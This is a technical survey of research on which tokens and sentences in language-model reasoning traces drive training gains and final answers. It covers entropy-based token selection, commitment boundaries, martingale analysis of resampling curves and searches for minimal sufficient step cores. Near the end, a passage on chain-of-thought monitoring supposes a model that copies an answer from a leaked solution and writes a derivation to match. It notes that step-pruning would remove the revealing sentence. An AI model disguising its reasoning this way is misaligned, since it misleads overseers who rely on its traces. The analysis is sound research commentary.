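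Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, asked how many of these tokens the training needs. They first collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems and computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. At about half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672 (just under one bit, if the logarithm is natural). Among frequent words, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest averages.

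Wang and colleagues then trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model twice, once with updates from all tokens and once with updates from only the 20% with the highest entropy. Using only the high-entropy tokens raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion one, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8-billion one. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%, or about three more of the 30 problems. Training the 8-billion model on only the other 80% of tokens made it clearly worse. A test on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, but they consider it less convincing because the model did poorly on AIME with either method.

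Part of this result follows from how the updates work. If a token has the raw score $z_k$ and the probability $p_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_k} = 1-p_k.$$

In training, a token that the model writes with 99.9% probability pushes its own score with a strength of 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a token at 50%. So even when training used every token, half of the tokens in a trace contributed almost nothing. This doesn't explain why the larger models improved when the researchers left out the rest of the low-entropy tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that those tokens discourage exploration.

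The result is about learning. A model that already multiplies reliably gains little from more training on multiplication, but it still has to multiply to get the answer. The trained models kept writing all the low-entropy tokens, and their responses became longer. The high-entropy minority may therefore account for nearly all of the improvement from training without accounting for the reasoning in any particular trace.

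*Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the basic finding for text. It added a comparison with randomly chosen tokens over three independent runs. Choosing by entropy was consistently better, especially when only a small share of tokens was chosen. The advantage was much weaker in visual reasoning, where a token's dependence on the image also matters.

Later work disputes whether high-entropy tokens are decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared them with tokens used to plan the solution. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning, and many of the others reflected only a choice of phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model wavering between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but rollouts from either word would lead to much the same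 result.

Entropy can also be high where the model is not wavering at all. Suppose that one token has a probability of 80% and 200 others share the remaining 20% equally. The entropy is about 2.25 bits, more than twice that of a coin toss between two tokens, even though there is a clear favourite. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore uses the gap between the two most probable tokens, which is 79.9 points in this example and zero for the coin toss. (A small gap can of course still separate two synonyms.)

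*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) provides the clearest sign that the tokens that matter for training differ from those that affect the outcome. Average entropy was high near the beginning of a response, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Replacing high-entropy tokens in the first fifth of a response affected its accuracy, while replacing those in the last fifth made little difference. Yet the tokens near the end were more important for training.

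Selecting tokens by criteria other than entropy can also improve training. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (ICML 2026) describes a pattern in which the model attends to text far back as it writes an introductory token, then immediately or shortly after writes an "anchor" token that later tokens attend to heavily. Giving these tokens extra credit in training improved results. If several different selections of tokens improve training, the improvement doesn't show that any one selection is the set that matters in a trace.

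### Where a weak and a strong model differ

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared two models on the same text. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, wrote solutions to mathematics problems. At each token, the researchers compared its next-token probabilities $p_b$ with the probabilities $p_r$ that Qwen3-8B, a much stronger reasoning model, gave at the same point:

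$$s_t = -\sum_y p_b(y)\log p_r(y) = H(p_b) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_b\,\|\,p_r).$$

The scores were extremely uneven, with an inequality of 0.936 on a scale from 0 (all tokens equal) to 1 (everything on one token). The highest scores clustered early, most often about 5% of the way through a solution. They also tended to fall where the small model was uncertain, but the formula partly guarantees this because its first term is the small model's entropy. For example, if both models give the same two tokens a 50% probability each, $s_t$ is still one bit even though their predictions are identical.

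In the more important experiment, the strong model wrote a single token whenever the score spiked, and then the small model continued. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. "Pass@8" is the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Who writes | Tokens from the strong model | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Strong model at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
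| Strong model at the start only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Strong model at high scores | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Strong model at high scores | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Small model with reasoning training | – | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Strong model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

The comparison with random and early positions is good evidence that it matters which tokens the strong model writes, because having it write 4% of the tokens in the right places had more effect than having it write 25% elsewhere.

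The lay summary of *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* says that about 8% of the words "account for most of the gap" between the models. This is easy to misread, because the 8% is primarily the share of tokens on which the models conspicuously disagree. When the strong model wrote 7% to 8% of the tokens, Pass@8 reached the level of the small model with reasoning training, which closes about 55% of the distance to the strong model. The figures for single-attempt accuracy are less striking, with 4% of the tokens closing a quarter of the distance and 13% closing about three fifths. In a second pair of models, based on Llama, the strong model had to write about 20% of the tokens to recover 91% of the difference in Pass@8. Even a small share can be many tokens, since 8% of a 3,000-token solution is 240 tokens.

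The researchers used a simple automatic classifier and found that planning tokens made up 33.3% of the takeovers, far above their 1.9% share of the small model's text. Two thirds of the takeovers were other kinds of tokens by this count, though the summary also describes the takeovers as mostly "planning moments".

One example of a takeover involves a word problem about a football match, which says that in the second half, team A scored a quarter of the goals scored by team B. The small model alone couldn't determine which goals this meant and repeated itself indefinitely. When the strong model supplied words such as "Hmm" and "Let me", the small model double-checked the sentence and reached the correct total of 16.

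The method finds the places where two particular models differ. A calculation that both would carry out correctly gets a low score even if the answer depends heavily on it, and the same solution would have different decision tokens if one of the models were replaced. The small model also had to be able to use the help, because the strong model contributed "Let me" and the small one did the checking.

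### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence that a single sentence can stand out in a reasoning trace in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They used forced answering on three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B, with problems from mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence, they recorded the forced answer and the model's confidence in that answer's first token.

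In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, confidence was mostly either near its level without any reasoning or near its final level. In the median trace, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9, 3,119 traces). Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. After it, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its no-reasoning and final levels in every trace they evaluated.

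The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens in the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, many traces passed through other answers that the model would have given with some confidence but later dropped. Different traces for the same problem tended to pass through the same earlier answers. On MATH-500, traces that passed through other answers averaged 688 tokens, while those that went straight to the final answer averaged 306.

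A model that has settled on its answer may not need the rest of the trace. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise from the activations when the model had settled, then stopped the trace there. On MATH-500, stopping quickly cut 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while stopping more cautiously cut 26% and kept 98%. Stopping every trace at a fixed percentage of its length did worse.

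An experiment on harder problems, from AIME 2025, suggests that the boundary sentence doesn't contain what one needs to know. The researchers changed a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

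The decisive sentence thus seems to depend on results the model wrote down earlier. If the answer depended on a single number, changing 20% of the numbers would alter it in about 20% of runs. If it depended on two, changing 20% of the numbers would alter it in 36% of runs and changing half would alter it in 75%, close to the observed 39% and 73%. This is only a rough average, and the changes could also hit numbers in the boundary sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how far back the dependence goes. An experiment that left that sentence unchanged would be cleaner. Scalena and colleagues showed that the whole text up to the boundary was enough for the answer, but they did not test the boundary sentence by itself.

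The comparison between the two sides is also uneven. Changes before the boundary were tested without any later text that might have repeated the correct numbers, while changes after it were tested with the first part intact, which could counteract them. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the model evidently still uses the later text, perhaps because it restates the result. This fits poorly with the paper's description of these sentences as having "little to no influence".

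Because the boundary is measured by forcing the model to answer, it may come long after the model chose its method, as in the hexadecimal problem. A sharp rise is also expected in mathematics, where a result is often missing until the line that computes it. The selection of traces matters too, because Scalena and colleagues kept only those in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. They caution that the phrase that asks for an answer pushes the model to commit to one, and that text after the boundary may have functions their measure can't detect.

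Outside such problems, a model may settle on an answer much later. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 250 games of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. After each sentence of the trace, the researchers asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. Its answer about the opponent settled at a median of 29% of the way through the trace when the opponent always defected, but at 88% when the opponent copied the model's previous move. Its choice of action settled at a median of 98%. This criterion is stricter than the largest single rise, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In 94.6% of the rounds against the copying opponent that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier, and its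 later reasoning changed the answer.

### The dispute over "wait"

If a few tokens matter most, "wait" is an obvious candidate. It often opens a sentence in which a model doubts its own work, and it is on the list of high-entropy words in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. One claim is that "wait" and similar words are information peaks, where the network's internal state contains an unusually large amount of information about the correct answer. But suppressing these words while the model writes does not necessarily hurt its accuracy.

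Both can be true. Information about the answer may be present at "wait" because of the text before it, in which case the word marks a state the model was already in. A model that can't write "wait" may also write "let me check" or redo the calculation, so suppressing the word may not prevent the recheck.

The word may not even have high entropy. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while "Wait", "But" and "Perhaps" were among the 1% with the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues had averaged the entropy of each frequent word over all its occurrences, which can produce a different list. A low probability means that the model rarely chooses such a word when it could, but doesn't show whether much changes when it does.

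Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" before and after the commitment boundary. These sentences were about as common after it as before, with no consistent difference across the three models, so these words don't reliably show that the answer is still open. In the geometry solution described at the start, only one of two similar self-checks made a difference.

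The football problem shows the opposite case. The small model did not recheck the ambiguous sentence on its own, but a few words from outside were enough to make it do so. How much a "wait" matters therefore depends on whether the model would have rechecked anyway and whether there is a mistake to find, neither of which can be inferred from the word alone.

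## How much of the outcome do the largest jumps account for?

Resampling after every step of a trace gives a curve of $p_t$, the probability that the model will end with a particular answer given the first $t$ of $T$ steps. $p_0$ is the probability given the prompt alone, and $p_T$ is 1 if the trace gave that answer and 0 if it gave another. Saying that a few steps account for most of the outcome means comparing the changes in $p_t$ at those steps with the total over all steps, and the result depends heavily on how one adds up the changes.

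### Signed and squared changes

If the changes keep their signs, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1}) = p_T-p_0.$$

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to distribute credit among tokens in training. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the credits for the tokens in a correct trace add up to 0.7, and those in an incorrect trace add up to −0.3.

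The alternative is to square each change before adding. A rise from 0.10 to 0.90 has a signed sum of 0.80 whether it happens in one jump or in 80 equal steps of 0.01, but the squared sum is 0.64 for the jump and only 0.008 for the steps. Suppose a trace rises by 0.40 in one jump and by another 0.40 in 40 equal steps. The jump accounts for half of the signed total but 98% of the squared total, so squaring gives the gradual rise almost no weight.

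Like the sum of squares, KL divergence gives one large jump more weight than many small steps over the same range. The jump from 0.10 to 0.90 contributes 2.54 bits, while the 80 small steps total about 0.03 bits. Signed sums have a different weakness when a curve both rises and falls. If $p_t$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.2 and then up to 1, the last jump accounts for 160% of the net rise.

The probability scale itself also favours some steps over others. Evidence that multiplies the odds of an answer by nine raises its probability from 50% to 90%, but only from 99% to 99.9%. Li and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds, in which the evidence from successive tokens simply adds up. On 200 traces by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the changes in probability were concentrated in fewer tokens than the evidence was. Some of the concentration therefore comes from the fact that a nearly certain answer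 has little room left to change. (They estimated both quantities by comparing token probabilities with and without the correct answer in the prompt, not from rollouts.)

### Why the squares have a fixed average

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. Denain and Steinhardt explain this with weather forecasts in *Beliefs Across Time*. If you expect tomorrow's information to raise your estimate of the chance of rain on Friday, you should raise the estimate today.

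A language model's probability $p_t$ is already an average over everything the model might write next, so averaging $p_{t+1}$ over the possible next steps gives $p_t$ again. *BRIAR* (2026) makes the same point about a model's probability of success. The equality holds whether the reasoning is good or bad, as long as the model continues as it normally would.

The expected squared change at one step follows from multiplying out the square, where $E_t$ is the average over continuations of the first $t$ steps:

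$$E_t[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2] = E_t[p_{t+1}^2] - 2p_t\,E_t[p_{t+1}] + p_t^2 = E_t[p_{t+1}^2]-p_t^2.$$

The last equality uses the martingale property, $E_t[p_{t+1}]=p_t$. Adding up all the steps and averaging over traces, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $E[p_T^2]-p_0^2$. Since $p_T$ is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its average is $p_0$. Therefore

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2\right] = p_0-p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0).$$

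Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this identity to test whether people revise their forecasts rationally. They illustrate it with the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, so the squared changes add up to 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, so they add up to 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

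The squared changes in $p_t$ add up to at most 0.25 on average, however long the trace is. Suppose each step moves $p_t$ up or down by 0.01 with equal chance until it reaches 0 or 1. Starting from 0.5, this takes 2,500 steps on average, and the squares add up to 0.25. With moves of 0.1, it takes only 25 steps on average, and the squares again add up to 0.25. The absolute changes add up to 25 with the small moves and 2.5 with the large ones, so there is no fixed total against which to measure a step's share.

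The identity doesn't determine how the total is spread across steps. For a trace of 144 steps with $p_0 = 0.5$, the total could come mostly from one large jump, or from 144 ups and downs of about 0.04 each. But the identity does imply that not every trace can move smoothly to its answer. A trace that climbed from 0.5 to 1 in 144 equal steps would contribute only 0.002, and other traces would have to make up the difference.

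Averaged over many traces, a step's share of the squared changes is also its share of the uncertainty that the traces resolve. If someone forecasts the outcome with the probability $p_t$, the average squared error is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is also the expected sum of the squared changes still to come. At $p_t = 0.9$, both are 0.09. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this relation to work out what is lost by stopping a model early. Squares are therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to predict answers, but this interpretation doesn't carry over to a single trace.

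Augenblick and Rabin show that the identity also holds for KL divergence if the new distribution comes first, and the total is then the entropy at the start. Bogdan and colleagues put the old distribution first, so their measure has no fixed total. It is infinite when a step rules out an answer that was possible before.

Forced answering isn't covered either, because it stops the model from continuing normally, and accuracy under forced answering can rise during a calculation that the model was always going to get right. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) splits the probability that the model would be correct if stopped now into a martingale and a systematic drift. The sharp rises that Scalena and colleagues found at the commitment boundary can include both.

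### Noise from the rollouts

Rollouts only give an estimate of $p_t$. With $N$ rollouts, the variance of the estimate is $p_t(1-p_t)/N$. At $p_t = 0.5$ and $N = 100$, the variance is 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.05. The difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance, 0.005, so its standard error is about 0.07.

These errors are small for any one step, but they add up. If $p_t$ stays at 0.5 throughout a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, the true squared changes are all zero. The measured ones add up to about 144 × 0.005 = 0.72, nearly three times the highest possible average total for real changes over whole traces. The largest apparent jump will typically be close to 0.2, and someone who looked only at the measured curve might mistake it for a pivotal step.

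Sampling noise is greatest for a flat curve at 0.5. At 0.98, the standard error of a difference is only 0.02. Bogdan and colleagues marked the statistically significant spikes and dips in their published curves and left out sentences after the model had converged on an answer. Significance testing helps, but testing 144 flat steps separately at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them.

Noise can also hide real influence. If the squared changes at 144 steps are equal and sum to 0.25, each step moves the probability by about 0.04, well below the standard error of 0.07. With 100 rollouts per step, a curve made of many small real changes looks much like a flat curve with noise.

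One remedy is to subtract the noise. If $\hat p_t$ is the estimate from $N$ rollouts, then

$$(\hat p_t-\hat p_{t-1})^2-\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N-1}-\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{N-1}$$

is correct on average as an estimate of the true squared change. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, applied a correction of this kind to models' changing beliefs about which experiments would succeed. Without it, even a perfectly rational agent would have seemed to overreact to new data. Neighbouring changes also share an estimate. If chance makes one estimate too high, the curve shows a false rise followed by a false fall of the same size.

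Subtraction removes the bias but leaves the scatter. In the flat trace of 144 sentences, the corrected total would still be off by about 0.1 in either direction, which is large compared with 0.25. Averaging over 20 such traces would reduce the error to a little over 0.02, so the corrected total is more useful for a collection of traces than for one.

It is better to split the rollouts when looking for pivotal steps. The experimenter uses 50 rollouts per prefix to pick the steps with the largest jumps and the other 50 to measure them. In a flat trace, the selected jump will look like nearly 0.3 in the first half of the data but will average zero in the second. Splitting raises the standard error from 0.07 to 0.1, so it may be worth drawing many more rollouts for the few selected steps.

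The software is another source of error. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) found that, at least with standard software, feeding a prefix back into a model does not exactly reproduce the state in which the model wrote it. This changed which tokens passed a threshold for importance. The paper recommends using software that gives the same result regardless of how it groups requests. Whichever software is used, it also recommends repeating the original measurement to see how much two identical runs differ.

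### Why curves drift upwards

The martingale property holds for a fair sample of the traces a model writes. Researchers often keep only the traces that reach the correct answer, and in those traces its probability rises on average at every step.

Suppose that $p_t$ is 0.5 and that the next step takes it to 0.9 or to 0.1 with equal chance. Over all traces, the average stays at 0.5. But 90% of the traces that end correctly went through 0.9, and only 10% went through 0.1, so their average after the step is 0.82. In general, the average rise among correct traces that share a prefix is

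$$E_t[p_{t+1}\mid\text{correct}]-p_t=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t(p_{t+1})}{p_t},$$

where the variance is taken over all the steps the model might write next. It is never negative.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves the same result in another form and connects it with the idea that a model accumulates evidence as it reasons. But the result also holds for coin tosses, which involve no reasoning. Among pairs of tosses that both come up heads, the probability of two heads rises from 25% before the first toss to 50% after it and 100% after the second. An upward trend in correct traces is therefore not evidence that their steps were useful.

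Selecting traces by outcome also changes the sum of squared jumps. In the earlier example, a model has a 2% chance per line of hitting on the key idea, with room for 50 lines. In traces that fail, its chance of success falls slowly from 64% to 0, and the squared changes add up to about 0.009. Traces that succeed contain the leap, and their squared changes add up to about 0.36 on average. Augenblick and Rabin describe the reverse case, a politician who wins an election unless he makes a gaffe. His chances rise slightly each day if he wins and collapse at once if he loses. Influence can therefore look concentrated or spread out depending on which outcome someone chose to study, even though the same process produced both.

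If the sample has a fixed number of correct and incorrect traces for each problem, as in *Thought Anchors*, weighting can correct for this selection. For a problem the model solves 25% of the time, the average for the correct traces should get a weight of 25% and the average for the incorrect traces a weight of 75%.

A similar drift appears when a model wrote the trace under a different prompt from the one used for resampling. Suppose a hint makes the model choose the step leading to 0.9 four times out of five, instead of half the time. If the experimenter then resamples without the hint, the average after the step is 0.74, up from 0.5. The curve rises because the hint influenced what the model wrote, and many slight preferences of this kind can produce a gradual climb without any sharp jump.

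### Measured curves on competition problems

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, by researchers at Apple, contains the most systematic set of such curves. They define a prefix's potential as the probability of reaching the correct answer from it, and estimated it with 128 rollouts. They subtracted the prefix's length from each rollout's length limit so that later prefixes didn't get more text in total.

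They sampled 128 responses each from six models on the AIME 2024 problems. They kept the correct responses to problems that a model did not always solve and measured the potential at 20 places in each response. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models are not reasoning models; they write out their work without special training for long traces. The table gives the share of the kept responses with each feature. A sharp rise is an increase of more than 40 percentage points from one measurement to the next, not counting the last two steps. In a late spike, the potential is still below 5% at the second-to-last measurement. A fall is a drop of at least 30 percentage points, possibly spread over several measurements. A steady curve never drops by more than 10 percentage points between neighbouring measurements.

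| Model | Sharp rise | Late spike | Fall | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 14% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 10% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 0% | 18% | 36% |

The sharp rises are too large to be noise, since 40 points is more than six standard errors of a difference. The researchers infer that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. But the table shows only how many responses had at least one sharp rise, not how much of the total change those rises account for. In the strongest reasoning model, 64% of the responses had none. A response that starts at 70% also can't have a sharp rise unless it falls first, so the counts depend on the difficulty of the problems. On the easier MATH-500, only 19% to 30% of responses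 had one.

A sharp rise also doesn't necessarily come from a single sentence. With 20 measurements, each interval covers about a twentieth of the response, or about 500 tokens in a response of 10,000. The potential may jump at one token in that interval or climb gradually throughout it.

The figures for steady curves need more caution. At a potential of 50%, a drop of 10 points is 1.6 standard errors, so sampling noise alone would make a flat curve at that level fail the test more than half the time. The erratic curves are consistent with the paper's theorem about rising potential, although the paper describes them as going against it. The theorem is about the average over correct responses, and individual curves of a martingale can rise and fall.

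Some of the jumps are easy to understand. In one problem about the dimensions of a box, Qwen2.5-7B set up the equations correctly, then tried a standard inequality that gives too weak a bound, and its potential dropped sharply. The potential recovered when the model wrote that two of the sides could be equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last large rise came at a simple arithmetic step that this model often gets wrong, even though it had reliably done harder arithmetic just before. A person reading the solution would probably have picked out the step about equal sides as important, but not the arithmetic.

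In another solution, the final spike came at the word "corresponding". The researchers suggest that this word made the model write down concrete values next. Without it, the model continued with unnecessary calculations and got the values wrong. In a different trace, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without raising its potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating that the answer was a guess. The final jump accounts for nearly all of the signed change in that trace, and understanding it means recognizing that the guess was lucky. The table's first column omits such jumps because the researchers excluded the last steps.

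They also built solutions that avoid most of the falls in potential. At each point, they sampled several possible chunks of text, measured the potential after each, and kept the one with the highest. The resulting curves rose almost steadily, and the text was more concise. Selecting the best chunk at every step should produce an upward drift, but the solutions do show that a model can reach the answer without long detours.

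### Giving a partial trace to another model

The researchers then tested whether the useful parts of a trace depend on the model that wrote it. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of AIME 2025 traces written by the much larger Qwen3-32B and had it finish them. As little as 20% of a trace markedly raised the small model's accuracy and let it solve problems it had not solved before. Traces by gpt-oss-20b, which is from a different model family, also helped, but less.

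This is good evidence that the text contains something another model can use, since a model from a different family would be unlikely to benefit from a trace that was only a private shorthand. But the experiment doesn't isolate the largest jumps. The small model received every sentence up to the cut, including setup, routine calculations and any abandoned attempts, and a fifth of a long trace can be thousands of tokens. Its success could come from one insight or from all the work a stronger model had already done.

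A second version of the experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are not reasoning models. They received the beginning of the clean solution that Qwen3-235B wrote after it had finished thinking, and again 20% was enough for a clear improvement. This result is harder to interpret because Qwen3-235B had already worked through the problem before it wrote the solution, so the first 20% of the solution could reflect decisions made well after the first 20% of the reasoning trace.

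## Can a model reach its answer from a few selected steps?

A trace that is cut short still contains every sentence before the cut, so researchers also have to delete steps from the middle to test whether a few selected steps are enough. If the model still gives the same answer, the remaining steps are sufficient. Such experiments offer the most direct support for the second half of the optimistic view, that understanding a few steps is enough. Chowdhury and Manocha's experiment, described earlier, used traces of about ten steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* applies the idea to traces that averaged between 68 and 191 sentences, and takes more precautions against trivial results.

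### Sufficiency and attainability

The researchers used five open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and R1-Distill-Qwen in three sizes. The problems came from MATH-500 and from HARP, a larger collection of competition problems. They kept a correct trace only if the model failed at least four of five attempts to answer the problem without a trace.

To test a subset $T$ of the steps, they gave the model the problem $x$, the subset, and a phrase $\sigma$ such as "So the answer is", and counted how many of five sampled answers matched the correct answer $a^*$:

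$$\text{sufficiency}(T)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_k(x,T,\sigma)=a^*\big].$$

A subset passed if at least four of the five answers were correct.

This test alone is too easy to pass. The sentence "The answer is 7" is sufficient whenever the answer is 7, because the model can copy it, but it explains nothing about how the model got there. The researchers therefore also required attainability, which measures how natural the subset is as a continuation of the problem. It uses perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. With $\text{PPL}$ for perplexity given the problem and $o$ for the full trace,

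$$\text{attainability}(T)=1-\frac{\text{PPL}(T)-\text{PPL}(o)}{\text{PPL}(\sigma a^*)-\text{PPL}(o)}.$$

The full trace scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0. For example, if the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5 and the bare answer has a perplexity of 21.5, a subset with a perplexity of 5.5 scores 0.8. The researchers accepted only subsets that scored at least 0.8.

Attainability rules out the bare answer, but it can easily miss a single unexplained leap in a longer text, because perplexity averages over all tokens. In a 300-token text with a perplexity of 1.5, replacing one token with one that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity only to about 1.54. On MATH-500, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave subsets of about the same size, so the exact threshold mattered little within that range.

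They also removed every step that gave the answer away, including steps that stated it and steps that were sufficient on their own. If the rest of the trace was no longer sufficient, they dropped the trace from the study. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on HARP, only 1,022 of 3,014 traces remained. Between a third and about half remained for the other R1-Distill models and OLMo-3, and about 70% for gpt-oss-20b. The precaution is reasonable, but it probably selects for traces that repeat themselves, since these are the most likely to stay sufficient after losing a few steps. The results below may therefore make traces in general look more compressible than they are.

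### The search for a core

The researchers cut each trace down to its shortest sufficient and attainable prefix, which contained between 34% and 64% of the steps on average. They then searched this prefix for a core, a subset of steps that is also sufficient and attainable but stops being so if any one step is removed. A prefix of 50 steps has about $10^{15}$ subsets, too many to try, so they used a greedy search, which removes steps one at a time and never puts one back.

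The main version of the search ranks steps by their influence on later steps. To measure this influence, the researchers computed how strongly small changes in the network's input at an earlier step would affect the token probabilities in a later step. They traced the strongest influences backwards from the last step of the prefix and dropped the steps this tracing did not reach. Then they tried removing the remaining steps, starting with the least influential. If the subset still passed both tests without a step, they left it out. Otherwise, they put it back and tried removing it again later.

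For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text, pick out the steps that contributed to the answer and rank them. In a third version, they removed steps in random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the shortened prefix.

| Model | HARP, by influence | HARP, random | HARP, Gemini | MATH-500, by influence | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
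| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

With the ranking by influence, the core makes up 18% to 31% of the prefix. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7% to 19% of the whole trace, or 10 to 17 sentences. That is a large reduction, though still more than the one or two pivotal sentences that resampling tends to highlight.

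The cores may also be somewhat too small, because five answers are a noisy test. A subset from which the model is right only 60% of the time still passes about one time in three, and the search retries failed removals. Testing each finished core with fresh samples would show how many are sufficient. Similar noise may also explain why Chowdhury and Manocha's finished cores kept the answer in only 86% of cases, even though their search deletes a step only if the answer stays the same.

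### Many sufficient subsets

A method that uses no information about the steps can still find a small sufficient subset. In the table, removing steps in random order left 22% to 33% of the prefix, usually only 2 to 4 percentage points more than the ranking by influence. For OLMo-3 on HARP, random order gave the smaller core, although an appendix gives 20.1% instead of 26.3% for the ranking by influence, which would reverse the result. The random search does have one advantage: it tests more removals one by one, so more of them pass by luck.

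A small core is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the steps the model relied on. Chowdhury and Manocha point out that a minimal core "need not be unique". In the hexadecimal trace, for example, sentences 32 and 33 give the same sum, so a search can remove whichever it tries first but must then keep the other. Both possible cores pass the same test, and neither shows which sentence the model used when it continued.

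The order of removal can also change the size of the core. Suppose a trace derives three facts in three sentences and then repeats them in a fourth. A search that removes the repetition first must keep the other three sentences, while one that removes the derivations first can keep only the repetition. This may be why Gemini's ranking did worse than chance. Gemini's instructions described restatements as steps that don't contribute, so the search using its ranking probably removed them first.

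Some steps must be much more likely than others to end up in a random core, whatever the order of removal. A probe trained to predict which steps the random search would keep was right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the cores' sizes doesn't show how much they overlap, since two cores of 15 sentences could share nearly all of them or hardly any. Running the random search many times on the same trace and counting how often each step survives would show the overlap.

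*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* suggests that the core may be a better target for monitoring than the full trace. But if several cores exist, a monitor that reads only one could miss what is in the others. Removing steps that state the answer adds to the problem. If a model had copied its answer from a leaked solution and then written a derivation to match, the sentence that mentioned the leaked answer would probably be among the first removed.

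### Predicting which steps belong to the core

The researchers also tested whether the network's activations contain information about which steps are important. Using the search by influence, they labeled steps in the final core as important and steps dropped in the first stage as removable. They left out the steps removed in between, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Their probes classified 80% to 84% of the steps correctly. When the network processed each step without the text before it, accuracy on HARP fell to between 57% and 73%, so most of the information depends on the context.

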